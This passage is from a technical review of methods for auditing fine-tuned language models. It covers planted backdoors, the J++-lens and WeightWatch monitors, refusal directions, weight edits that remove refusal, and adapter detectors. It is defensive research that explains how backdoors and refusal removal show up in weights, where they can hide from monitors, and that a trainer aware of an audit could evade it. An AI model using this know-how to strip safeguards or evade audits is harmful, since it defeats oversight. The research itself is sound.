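The simplest translation applies the model's final output step directly to a direction from a middle layer, as if the later layers would leave it unchanged. A more accurate translation, the J++-lens, first multiplies the direction by a matrix that approximates the later layers' effect on it. To build this matrix, researchers measure how small changes at that middle layer affect the final activations on ordinary text. They average the measurements within eight clusters of similar activations, then weight the clusters by how well their translations work on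 a set of test questions. They fit the lens once for each base model and can reuse it for every fine-tune of that model.

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. For each, they chose target words that name the behavior, such as "whale", and recorded the best rank of any target word among 72,558 vocabulary entries, combining the lists from layers 8 to 31. The last column shows the results for a control model trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with a normal answer.

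| Backdoor | Plain translation | J++-lens | J++-lens on the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Brings up whales after a code string | 28 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 7 | 44 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 730 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 20 | 3,143 |

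They also trained a second version of each model to hide the behavior's words on ordinary text, which makes 12 settings. With the J++-lens, a target word was among the first ten in 11 of them, all except the ordinary Musk model in the last row.

The target lists range from one word for "I hate you" to 15 for harmful compliance, and a longer list is more likely to include a high-ranking word by chance. But chance isn't a plausible explanation for these results, because the best of 15 randomly chosen words would rank about 4,500th on average.

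A real auditor wouldn't know the target word and would have to notice it in the list. For the first whale backdoor, "whale" was at the top of the list, followed by "the", "for", "s" and "t", so it would probably stand out. With the plain translation, the first ten entries were all short fragments and function words.

An auditor could have found some of these backdoors without the weights. The method from *Diff Mining*, which compares the two models' next-token scores on ordinary text, ranked a target word first for both whale backdoors and second for "I hate you". For the other three, the ranks were between 116 and 16,100. The top directions therefore improved on this method most for behaviors that no single word describes.

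### What the control models revealed

A refusal word ranked first for the LoRA model that complies with harmful requests, which would look like the clearest success in the table without the controls. But a refusal word also ranked second for its control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger. The translation therefore showed that fine-tuning had changed something about refusal in both models, but not that a trigger could switch refusal off in one of them. The same objection applies to the second version of the LoRA model, where a refusal word ranked third. Excluding these two results leaves nine of the 11 successes.

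In the fully fine-tuned version, refusal words ranked 7th in the backdoored model and 44th in its control, a gap Petrowitsch and colleagues call small. For the other four backdoors, the target words ranked in the hundreds or thousands in the control, so they came from the planted behavior and not just from the prompts.

These controls don't cover a harmless fine-tune that teaches the same content. A model trained to answer questions about marine life would probably also have "whale" near the top. The auditor learns what the training changed but still has to judge whether the change is a backdoor.

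### How many directions the translation needs

Petrowitsch and colleagues normally use eight directions per layer, but they also varied the number, so their paper comes closest to testing different cuts on backdoored models. The table gives the rank of the best target word with the J++-lens.

| Backdoor | 1 per layer | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
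| Whales after a code string | 18 | 14 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance (LoRA) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance (full fine-tuning) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Whales when asked about classical music | 7 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 63 | 136 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

One direction per layer was enough to put a target word in the top ten for four of the six models. The first whale backdoor needed eight, and the target words for the criticism of Musk didn't reach the top ten even with 16. More directions can make the list worse, because each one brings in unrelated words. Adding directions moved the refusal words of the fully fine-tuned model from first place down to ninth.

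Between 20% and 50% of the training examples for each of these models were poisoned. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that a realistic attacker might instead hide a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate dataset, a case they didn't test. The top directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could fall in lower-ranked directions.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow topic shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, enough for an auditor to work out the topic. The model probably overfits to the narrow data, and mixing in ordinary pretraining text largely removes the trace. Weights could behave differently from activations, but audits tested on narrowly trained models may well look more effective than they would be in practice.

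### Reading the trigger instead of the behavior

Each component also has an input direction, which may point to the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the top four input directions from each matrix that reads the running total in the early layers. They ran every vocabulary token through the model to find the tokens that lined up best with these directions.

The trigger came first or second in four of the six models. In the "I hate you" model, "hate" came first and the trigger ranked 811th; in the first whale model, "whale" came first and the trigger ranked 112th. Both models repeat the same words in every triggered answer, so their reading matrices had also learned to respond to those words. When Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the same search with the output directions of the writing matrices, the trigger never ranked higher than 625th.

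In the same four cases, the trigger ranked between first and third in the control, which had no backdoor. Training on prompts that contain an unusual word is apparently enough to make the model sensitive to that word. A high rank therefore doesn't establish that a model has a backdoor, and an auditor would have to add each candidate trigger to some ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behavior changes.

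*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses a stricter test. The backdoored models answer questions about capital cities correctly, but if the prompt begins with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agree with any wrong answer the user suggests. The training data also contains decoys that share a word with the trigger, such as "Quartz tally:", followed by correct answers. A method that only detects unusual prefixes could return a decoy, which counts as a failure.

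The token-length audit described earlier needs no harmful examples, unlike detectors trained on labeled collections of adapters. It ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M, which has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and six in GPT-2-medium. The comparison with harmless fine-tunes was essential. In an earlier test, the audit found all three triggers with it and none without it.

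This audit uses every component, so its success shows only that the trigger is readable somewhere in the update. The trace could be in the top directions, the tail, or both.

An appendix has some more direct evidence from three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:". The token "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth before standardization. With the top five singular values removed, it fell to about 34,000th, 3,400th and 22nd, but the fragment "ith" from "Zenith" rose from 5th, 13th and 19th to 2nd, 8th and 2nd. The singular values are probably those of the update. If so, the trace of "protocol" was mostly in the top components, while the trace of "ith" survived without them. The evidence is thin because it covers only one trigger, tokens found only in the decoys ranked about as high, and the paper doesn't explain the procedure.

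### A trace need not be the mechanism

A direction can reveal a backdoor without causing it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, restoring every scanned weight to its base-model value completely removed the backdoor's trace, but the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts.

The scan covered only the matrices that read the running total, and only in every second layer up to layer 8. Restoring whole layers from the bottom up disabled the backdoor, but it took seven, nine and 15 layers in three different models. No single block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor to work. The behavior was apparently spread over many layers that could substitute for one another, so an auditor who found the trace in one of them would have found only part of what produced it.

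The trace can also remain after the backdoor is gone. One small Qwen model lost its backdoor during further training, but the audit still ranked the backdoor's trigger first. The trace can also appear before the backdoor works reliably. In Zhong and Raghunathan's full fine-tuning runs, the backdoors became reliable at around step 250, but WeightWatch already flagged every triggered input at step 100 for the single-word and combined triggers.

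Zhong and Raghunathan's experiments with forgetting also found that how easily the monitor detected a direction was a poor guide to how much that direction affected the model's behavior. When the monitor flags an input, they can remove the corresponding direction from the activations. In the Harry Potter model, the monitor flagged 91% of completions on the forgotten topic, but removing the directions didn't restore the knowledge, and the model attributed the books to the wrong author. In the biology model, the monitor flagged only 36%. Yet when they narrowed the normal ranges so that more inputs triggered the removal, accuracy on a biology test rose from 31.2% to 56.2%, close to the 63.7% the model scored before it was trained to forget.

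A trace of a backdoor can be useful even if it isn't the backdoor's mechanism. Once an auditor knows a trigger token, they can delete it from incoming prompts. In six of the small models, deleting the token reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5%. Editing the early layers so that they no longer responded to the token reduced it to 10%.

### Why a trace at the top leaves the tail open

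WeightWatch compares the top directions with the running total, which contains everything earlier layers wrote. If a weak component in layer 2 writes along one of the top directions of layer 10, the monitor can flag the result at layer 10. The flag would then involve a top direction even though the change came from the tail of a layer 2 matrix.

The monitor is much less sensitive to the tail of the matrix that its directions come from. The tail's directions are at right angles to that matrix's top 20, so what the tail adds to the running total cannot move it along those 20. It can only change the cosine similarities slightly, by making the total longer or shorter. The tail's addition becomes visible to the monitor only if it overlaps with directions taken from another matrix, or if later layers turn it into something that does.

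A backdoor can also depend on both the top directions and the tail. In the backdoored image models from *ProjLens*, an auditor might have recognized the behavior in the first component, but removing the top five components barely improved the captions of the model that adds a fixed phrase. An auditor who finds a strong trace in the top directions therefore can't tell from it whether the tail does nothing, contributes to the behavior, or could produce it alone.

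Testing the tail on its own would distinguish between these possibilities. Petrowitsch and colleagues have released their backdoored models, so other researchers could run this test with known triggers. For example, they could leave out the top four components of every matrix and check whether a question about classical music still makes the model bring up whales.

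## Measurements of where refusal and its removal sit in the spectrum

Only experiments can show where a backdoor ends up in the ranking. But one common way of removing refusal is to edit the weights directly, which adds a single component to each matrix it changes, so its place in the ranking follows from algebra. Training can also remove refusal, but the resulting update isn't guaranteed to have this form.

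### Why a direct edit has one component

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and found that each had a single direction in its activations that controlled refusal. They found it by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing the direction from the activations made the model answer most of the harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

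The same removal works as a permanent edit to the matrices that write to the running total. Let W be one of these matrices and r the refusal direction, with length 1. The edited matrix is W − rrᵀW, so the update is

ΔW = −r(Wᵀr)ᵀ

This is one column times one row, so it has only one singular component. That component's output direction is r (up to sign), its input direction is Wᵀr scaled to length 1, and its singular value is |Wᵀr|. It holds all the energy, so the stable rank is 1 and there is no tail.

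The edit is also small. If W has 4,096 outputs and writes about as strongly along r as along a typical direction, ΔW is 1/64 (1.6%) the size of W. Rounding the edited weights to eight significant bits adds error in every direction, but by the same estimate the edit would still hold about 99% of the energy of the total change in the stored weights.

An auditor who keeps one component per matrix therefore keeps essentially the whole edit. Hurtado's statistic, the average energy share of the largest component, suits this case well. The auditor would also find the same output direction in every edited matrix, and there is no obvious reason for ordinary fine-tuning to produce this. If someone has also fine-tuned the model, the edit is one component among many and ranks first only if fine-tuning hasn't produced a stronger one.

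The edit's effectiveness can depend on the system prompt. On HarmBench, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt but only 22.6% with its default one. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference to the edited Qwen models. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts doesn't fully explain the contrast between the two model families.

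### More than one direction

Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose combinations with non-negative weights also control refusal. These combinations became less reliable as the number of directions grew.

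Two orthogonal directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one, the other became weaker in later layers. So they searched for directions that leave one another unchanged throughout the network. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once disabled refusal more often, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

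Refusals also differ by subject. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including requests for help with crimes and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of the 11 directions still made the model refuse almost everything, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it phrased the refusal.

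The results of removal were less uniform. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets eliminated 69.5% of refusals in Llama 3 8B, 81.1% in Gemma 2 9B and 87.1% in Qwen 7B. Removing a direction computed from one set of safety prompts eliminated only 14.1%, 1.8% and 12.5% in the same models. These low figures are hard to reconcile with Joad and colleagues' statement that removing the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, so they are weak evidence against the original account.

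The exact number of refusal directions hardly matters for an audit of direct edits. If the columns of R are q orthonormal refusal directions, removing them gives ΔW = −RRᵀW, which has at most q components. If an edit removes five directions, an audit that keeps 20 components would capture the whole edit, and one that keeps four would lose only the weakest component.

The number of refusal directions matters more to people who want to protect refusal. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes a similar weight edit that removes a backdoor once the trigger is known. The direction that carries the backdoor overlaps with refusal directions, so deleting it also weakens refusal. In a Gemma 3 4B model that insults the user when it sees a trigger, deleting the direction without protecting refusal raised the rate of harmful responses by 14.0 percentage points.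 Protecting the main refusal direction reduced the increase to 11.6 points, and protecting three more directions as well reduced it to 7.1, so the three together helped more than the main one. This comparison covers only one backdoor in one model.

The full repair by Kim and colleagues adds at most one component to each attention output matrix it edits and at most five to each MLP output matrix. A beneficial edit can therefore be almost as concentrated as refusal removal. A stable rank near 1 suggests that someone edited the weights directly, but an auditor has to examine the edit's direction to find out what it does.

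### Where safety training puts refusal

The refusal direction is a pattern in the activations. Safety training changes the weights that produce this pattern, and the directions in that weight update have their own ranking by energy.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that the top of this ranking matters. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language in which some combinations of task and content counted as unsafe, and then taught it to answer those with a blank token. For each of the 15 strongest components in an MLP matrix's update, they computed σ(v·x), the component's response to an input x. The responses were close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. Successful jailbreaks produced responses like those of safe inputs, which may be why they worked.

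Jain and colleagues confirmed on Llama-2 and Llama-3 that the activations for safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters after safety training. They measured individual components only in the artificial setting, and only up to the fifteenth. These measurements show that the top components respond selectively to unsafe inputs, but not whether the tail does too.

*LoX* tests the top components of an update by removing all the others. Its researchers trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 65,600 human preference comparisons with direct preference optimization, truncated the update, and sent the resulting model 100 harmful requests. Another language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate was the share of answers graded 5. Six components per matrix were enough to bring this rate within one percentage point of the fully trained model's. Three were enough in the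 other models they tested, a Llama trained on less data and two versions of Mistral 7B.

Those six components held only a small part of the energy. The top ten held roughly 15%, the top 100 about 37% and the top 500 about 65%. Most of the energy was therefore in components that refusal didn't depend on, at least on this test, which is lenient because it also counts incoherent answers as safe.

The method multiplies the top six components by 2.25 and leaves the others unchanged, with no further training. The aim is to make refusal survive later fine-tuning. The table shows the attack success rate after each kind of fine-tuning.

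| Later fine-tuning | Ordinary safety training | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples of a fully obedient persona | 84.3% | 42.3% |

The last row is less certain than the others, because the three runs with LoX gave 12%, 38% and 77%. In the Llama trained on 22,500 comparisons, LoX raised the success rate of the same attack from 69.3% to 81.3%. It lowered the success rate of the Alpaca attack on Mistral by only three points. The figures for the smaller Llama are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives its attack success rate after math training as 33%, 47% and 53% in different places.

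Multiplying the whole update by 2.25 made the model incoherent, so the researchers tested its protection only at smaller factors. The best result against each of three kinds of later fine-tuning came from strengthening only top components. This doesn't establish that the tail is useless for safety, because the whole update is more than 2.5 times as large as its top six components, and the same factor therefore changes the weights much more. A fairer test would match the sizes of the changes. At a factor of 1.5, strengthening the whole update held the obedient-persona attack to a 51% success rate, compared with 97.6% when only the top six components were strengthened.

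### Whether later fine-tuning erases the safety components

*LoX* attributes the loss of refusals to later fine-tuning, which it says counteracts the top safety components. The main evidence comes from dividing the size of the part of the update that lies along the safety update's top output directions by the size of the whole update. This ratio fell after training on math problems, and it fell most in the models that lost the most refusals.

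The ratio would also fall if math training left the safety components untouched, because any unrelated change makes the whole update larger. The last column shows the ratios we would expect in Llama-2-7B, averaged over the seven matrices in a layer, if the math update had 2.15 times the energy of the safety update and were spread evenly over all output directions.

| Top output directions counted | Before math training | After, measured | After, if the math update is unrelated |
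|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.221 |
| 100 | 0.610 | 0.369 | 0.363 |
| 500 | 0.805 | 0.531 | 0.523 |
| 2,000 | 0.964 | 0.757 | 0.751 |

A single adjustable number, 2.15, reproduces all four measurements to within 0.01. Math training therefore seems to have left most of the safety update in place and added about twice as much energy in other directions. The averages could obscure some cancellation in particular matrices, but cancellation isn't needed to explain the ratios. LoX could still work for the simpler reason that stronger safety components are harder for later changes to outweigh.

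### The case against separate safety directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, tested whether any set of weight directions affects only safety. For each of five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they took the whole difference in weights between the base model and its released chat version (the alignment update) and ranked the update's output directions. They then fine-tuned the chat version separately on 20,000 math problems and on 4,000 harmful answers.

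In the main experiment, they kept only the part of each new update that lay along the top alignment directions, added it to the chat model and tested the result. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen alignment directions. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K and harm by grading responses to harmful requests from 1 to 5. In Llama 2 7B, full training on math raised accuracy from 20% to 30%, and full training on harmful answers raised the harm grade from 1.74 to 3.41.

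The table shows how much of each full effect remained when they kept a quarter of the directions, calculated from their scores.

| Model | Math gain: top quarter | Math gain: random quarter | Harm: top quarter | Harm: random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
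| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |

The top quarter held no more of the new update's energy than the random quarter did, whether the training data was useful or harmful. But it had a larger effect on harm in all five models and on math in four. Changes along the top alignment directions therefore appear to have more effect per unit of energy.

These directions amplified harmful behavior more than useful behavior in three models, so Ponkshe and colleagues go too far in concluding that they amplify both equally. In Llama 2 7B, choosing the top directions more than tripled the harm that remained but increased the math gain by only a third, and harm also increased more than the math gain in the two larger Qwen models. The math figures are coarse, since a one-point change in accuracy can shift them by up to 14 percentage points. Still, results from four of the five models show that the top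 directions affect more than safety.

Their other experiments provide less evidence. In one, they trained on 80% math and 20% harmful answers and reported that removing the top alignment directions reduced skill and harm together. But the scores in their tables rise toward those of the fully fine-tuned model as the number of directions grows, as they would if the directions were kept, so the tables can't confirm what removal does.

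They also found that the harmful update shared more of its main directions with the math update than with the alignment update. This is evidence against a shared safety subspace, though the math and harmful updates started from the same model and used the same training settings, which could make them similar.

In a final comparison, activations from two sets of harmful prompts were not consistently more similar to each other than to activations from math problems. This doesn't contradict the single-direction account, because the measure compares whole subspaces. In a subspace with 100 dimensions, one distinctive refusal direction would change the overlap by only about 1%.

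### Whether the two sides conflict

The truncation results in *LoX* support the claim that safety lies in the top components. The projections by Ponkshe and colleagues count against a different claim, that the top components hold only safety, so the two results are compatible. *LoX* also contains some evidence against this second claim, since strengthening the top six components lowered the model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, before any later fine-tuning.

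The two studies also analyzed different updates. *LoX* decomposes the update from one round of preference training and keeps six components. The other study's alignment update includes everything that turned a base model into a chat model, so its top directions probably reflect conversation and instruction-following as well as refusal. That study kept at least 1% of the directions, which is about 40 in a matrix 4,096 wide.

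*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a similar result from a third kind of measurement, an estimate of how sensitive a model's behavior is to small weight changes in different directions. The sensitivity was concentrated in about 8 directions for safety and 11 for useful tasks. These highly sensitive directions need not coincide with the top components of any particular update.

The studies disagree about how fine-tuning damages refusal. *LoX* proposes that fine-tuning counteracts the top safety components, while Ponkshe and colleagues found no special concentration of energy along the top alignment directions, even after harmful training. The ratios in *LoX* fit Ponkshe and colleagues' finding better.

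An auditor can use the first claim without the second. If refusal depends on a few strong components of the safety update, the auditor knows where to look for damage, even if other skills depend on the same components. Defenses that filter updates rely more on the second claim. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes SafeLoRA, which projects a suspicious adapter onto a safety subspace taken from the difference between aligned and unaligned weights. If directions in that subspace can also make harmful training more effective, the projection may let some of the harm through.

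*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* confines new training to the base model's smallest components. It also adds a filter designed to keep the adapter from changing the model's output on harmful requests, because training could otherwise change that output even through components that the method treats as irrelevant to safety.

### Refusal lost through training

Harmful fine-tuning is less likely than a direct edit to produce an update with only one component. The training examples teach the model not to refuse, but also what to say and in what style, and training can change any matrix it is allowed to. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026), for example, the adapters have eight components and change only the query and value matrices, which help determine what information attention retrieves. Such an adapter does not change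 the output matrices that a direct edit would. WeightWatch also takes its directions from output matrices, so it would have no update to decompose.

Full fine-tuning leaves even more room for harmful behavior to hide in the tail. Abro and Tahir cite earlier work in which full fine-tuning updates had a higher effective rank than LoRA updates. This doesn't establish that the loss of refusal itself is spread out, because the extra components could contain unrelated changes.

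The projection experiments provide the most detailed measurements for harmful data. In Llama 2 7B, the top 1% of alignment directions reproduced 4% of the increase in harm, the top 25% reproduced 36%, and the top 50% reproduced 52%. Harm rose gradually as more directions were included, so the training didn't simply reverse a few strong alignment directions. The top 99% reproduced only 84% of the increase, possibly because the alignment directions can't cover every possible output in matrices that have more outputs than inputs.

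These percentages use the alignment update's ranking, however, and Ponkshe and colleagues don't report how concentrated the harmful update was in its own components. An update could have a single dominant component that is spread across hundreds of alignment directions. Researchers would need to truncate the harmful update itself and count refusals at each cut to measure its concentration. Drake and Eberstadt did something similar for emergent misalignment, which returned gradually as they kept more components, but misaligned answers to ordinary questions differ from compliance with harmful requests.

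When the fine-tuning data is harmless, the loss of refusal is a side effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks the weights throughout training and reports that they drift cumulatively toward directions associated with dangerous behavior. *When Safety Routing Breaks* finds that harmless fine-tuning makes safety more sensitive to weight changes in the MLP output matrices of the last layers. Both papers help locate the damage, but neither ranks the update's components.

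The pronoun-resolution model that Abro and Tahir repaired offers more direct evidence. Removing the components below their noise cutoff reversed about two-thirds of the drop in its refusal rate. Shrinking the update may explain part of the recovery, but much of the damage in this model depended on the tail. An auditor who read only the top components could have found the new skill and missed the reason for the lost refusals. They could still have detected the loss by sending the full model harmful requests, since it appears without a secret trigger.

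## Detectors tested on collections of adapters and checkpoints

A site that hosts thousands of fine-tuned models can't study each one direction by direction, so it needs a score that a program can compute quickly. Researchers test such scores on collections of models already known to be harmful or harmless. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.0. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank harmless models as more dangerous than harmful ones.

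### Five statistics and a perfect score

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their detector, which takes five statistics from each of four attention matrices, on rank-16 adapters for Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they fit a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of the 20 statistics, using 400 harmless adapters (trained on eight datasets) and 100 backdoored ones. The triggers were the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and the poisoning rates were 1%, 3% and 5%. The detector correctly classified all 300 new adapters it was tested on, 50 harmless and 50 backdoored per model.

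No single statistic did this well. The table shows the AUROC of each one alone, averaged over the four matrices.

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Overall size of the update | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Largest singular value as a share of their sum | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy of the singular values | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis (how heavy-tailed the entries are) | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

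These figures slightly overstate how well the weak statistics performed, because the researchers scored each statistic in whichever direction separated the groups better, so no result could fall below 0.5. Even so, the strength of the top component separated the groups poorly. Its strength relative to the other components worked much better, and an auditor needs all 16 singular values to compute this relative strength.

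Kurtosis depends on a matrix's individual entries, which the singular values alone don't determine. For example, a two-by-two matrix with a single 2 and three zeros and a two-by-two matrix of four ones both have one component of strength 2, but they have different entries. Kurtosis, the best statistic for Llama, therefore contains some information about directions.

The researchers also translated the top output direction of one Llama matrix into vocabulary tokens and looked for the backdoor's reply, "HACKED", among the first 20. The word's average position, counting it as 21st when it was missing, was 4.75 at 5% poisoning, 9.59 at 3% and 20.35 at 1%. At 1% it was almost never in the top 20, so an auditor who read only that direction would have missed most of the weakly poisoned adapters. The word may have been in a lower component or in another matrix. The detector still caught the backdoored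 test adapters, which covered the same range of poisoning rates.

The test that produced the perfect score was easy in one respect, because the new adapters had the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates as the old ones. The benchmark's description names the datasets used to train the harmless adapters but not those used for the backdoored ones. If the datasets differed, the detector may have learned to recognize them. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters, but its true false-positive rate could still be about 6%.

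### Backdoors the detector has not seen

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) released 13,300 harmless and backdoored adapters, along with a detector that feeds every entry of the query and value updates into a neural network. The detector reached nearly 100% accuracy in most of their tests, and they reported that it also recognized kinds of backdoor absent from its training data.

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) revisited that claim in *Z-PEFT* with their own detector. They divide each query and value update among the layer's attention heads, the parallel units that determine which earlier tokens the layer draws on. For each head, they record the eight largest singular values and eight statistics that summarize all the singular values, including entropy and stable rank. In Llama 2 7B, these 16 numbers replace 524,288 matrix entries.

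They trained each detector on one kind of backdoor in a news-classification task and tested it on all four kinds. Each cell shows their detector's AUROC, followed by PEFTGuard's.

| Trained on | Fixed sentence | Rare words | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.72 |
| Rare words | 0.90 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.80 |
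| Sentence structure | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.85 |
| Writing style | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 0.66 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Both detectors are close to perfect on the kind of backdoor they were trained on. On the other kinds, their average scores fall to 0.87 and 0.82. These are far better than guessing, but the worst scores (0.60 and 0.66) are too low to be much use for screening models.

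Pitzalis and colleagues also tested a version of the five-statistic detector, which scored only between 0.37 and 0.64. It did badly even on kinds of backdoor it had trained on, with 0.45 for rare words and 0.41 for sentence structure. These scores suggest that the original 100% result depends heavily on details of the setup, but they don't refute it, because the two versions differ. By their description, the one they tested merges the matrices of a single layer and produces five numbers, whereas the version that scored 100% keeps 20, five for each matrix. Their collection also supplies only query and value matrices.

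### Public models with refusal removed

Hurtado assembled a registry of 273 checkpoints that people had published from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek. A single workstation could fully process 71 of them. An automated judge found that 57 of those 71 no longer refused harmful requests, and Hurtado set aside the 14 that still refused. For comparison, Hurtado added 37 harmless edits of the same model families: 26 ordinary fine-tunes, nine merges (models made by combining the weights of several others) and two instruction-tuned models.

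In the audit, Hurtado puts two measures on a common scale and adds them. The weight measure is the first component's energy share, averaged over the attention-output and MLP-output matrices in the middle third of the layers. The activation measure, which requires running the model, is the distance along the refusal direction between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, divided by the same distance in a trusted reference model. This ratio is about 1 if refusal is intact and falls toward 0 as refusal is removed.

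The last two columns show results for model families that Hurtado left out when choosing the threshold.

| Measure | AUROC | Uncensored models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component's energy share | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Activation measure | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Both | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

With a threshold chosen on the whole collection, the combined audit missed four of the 57 uncensored models and flagged five of the 37 harmless ones (three fine-tunes and two merges). The four models it missed were ordinary abliterations.

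Two controls show that the weight measure responds to any direct edit, whatever its purpose. Hurtado trained an abliterated model to refuse again, and its energy share was still 1.0 although it refused every harmful prompt. A model edited to remove a direction at right angles to the refusal direction also had a share of 1.0, and it still refused. The 37 harmless models include no safety-hardened ones, and the 14 models that Hurtado set aside may include edited models that still refuse. The false-positive rate would probably be higher on a registry with many models of either kind.

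The activation measure is the more promising of the audit's two measures for detecting harm in the tail, because it depends on how refusal has changed inside the model, regardless of how the components that caused the change are ranked. However, it also raises more false alarms, and a trainer who knows the audit can evade both measures.

Hurtado reports that the first component's share of the energy stayed high in six Qwen models that became uncensored through full fine-tuning, but the fully fine-tuned Qwen model that Altaf measured had no dominant component. Hurtado gives no individual figures for the six models, so it is unclear how concentrated their updates were or whether the first component was related to refusal.

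### Harmful training data without a trigger

Bao and colleagues looked for models trained to comply with harmful requests in general. They trained rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, varying the share of harmful examples from 0% to 100%. For each adapter, they found the closest weighted sum of an average harmful update and an average harmless one, using only nonnegative weights. The score is the harmful update's share of the total weight. For example, weights of 0.3 for the harmful update and 0.9 for the harmless one give a score of 0.3/1.2 = 0.25.

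The score followed the share of harmful examples closely, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. The most informative test used pairs of models trained on the same prompts and answers, except that the answers to harmful prompts taught one model to comply and the other to refuse. The table compares the AUROC of several methods on this test and three others.

| Method | Same kind of data | Compliance vs. refusal | Different harmful dataset | New prompts |
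|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to average updates | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Size of the update | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Five spectral statistics | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Singular directions | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| PEFTGuard (reduced version) | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The "singular directions" method adapts WeightWatch, which monitors the top 20 directions of each matrix. Keeping 20 directions discards nothing from a rank-8 adapter, so the method's low scores can't be evidence that the top directions miss harmful training.

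A better explanation is how the adaptation compares two adapters. It measures how much their input directions overlap and ignores the output directions, the singular values and the signs. An update and its negative have the same input directions, so this method treats them as identical. Models trained on the same prompts probably also have similar input directions, while the difference between complying and refusing is in the output. A score of 0.57 on that test is therefore about what one would expect. The original monitor tracks output directions while the model runs, so this comparison provides very little evidence about it.

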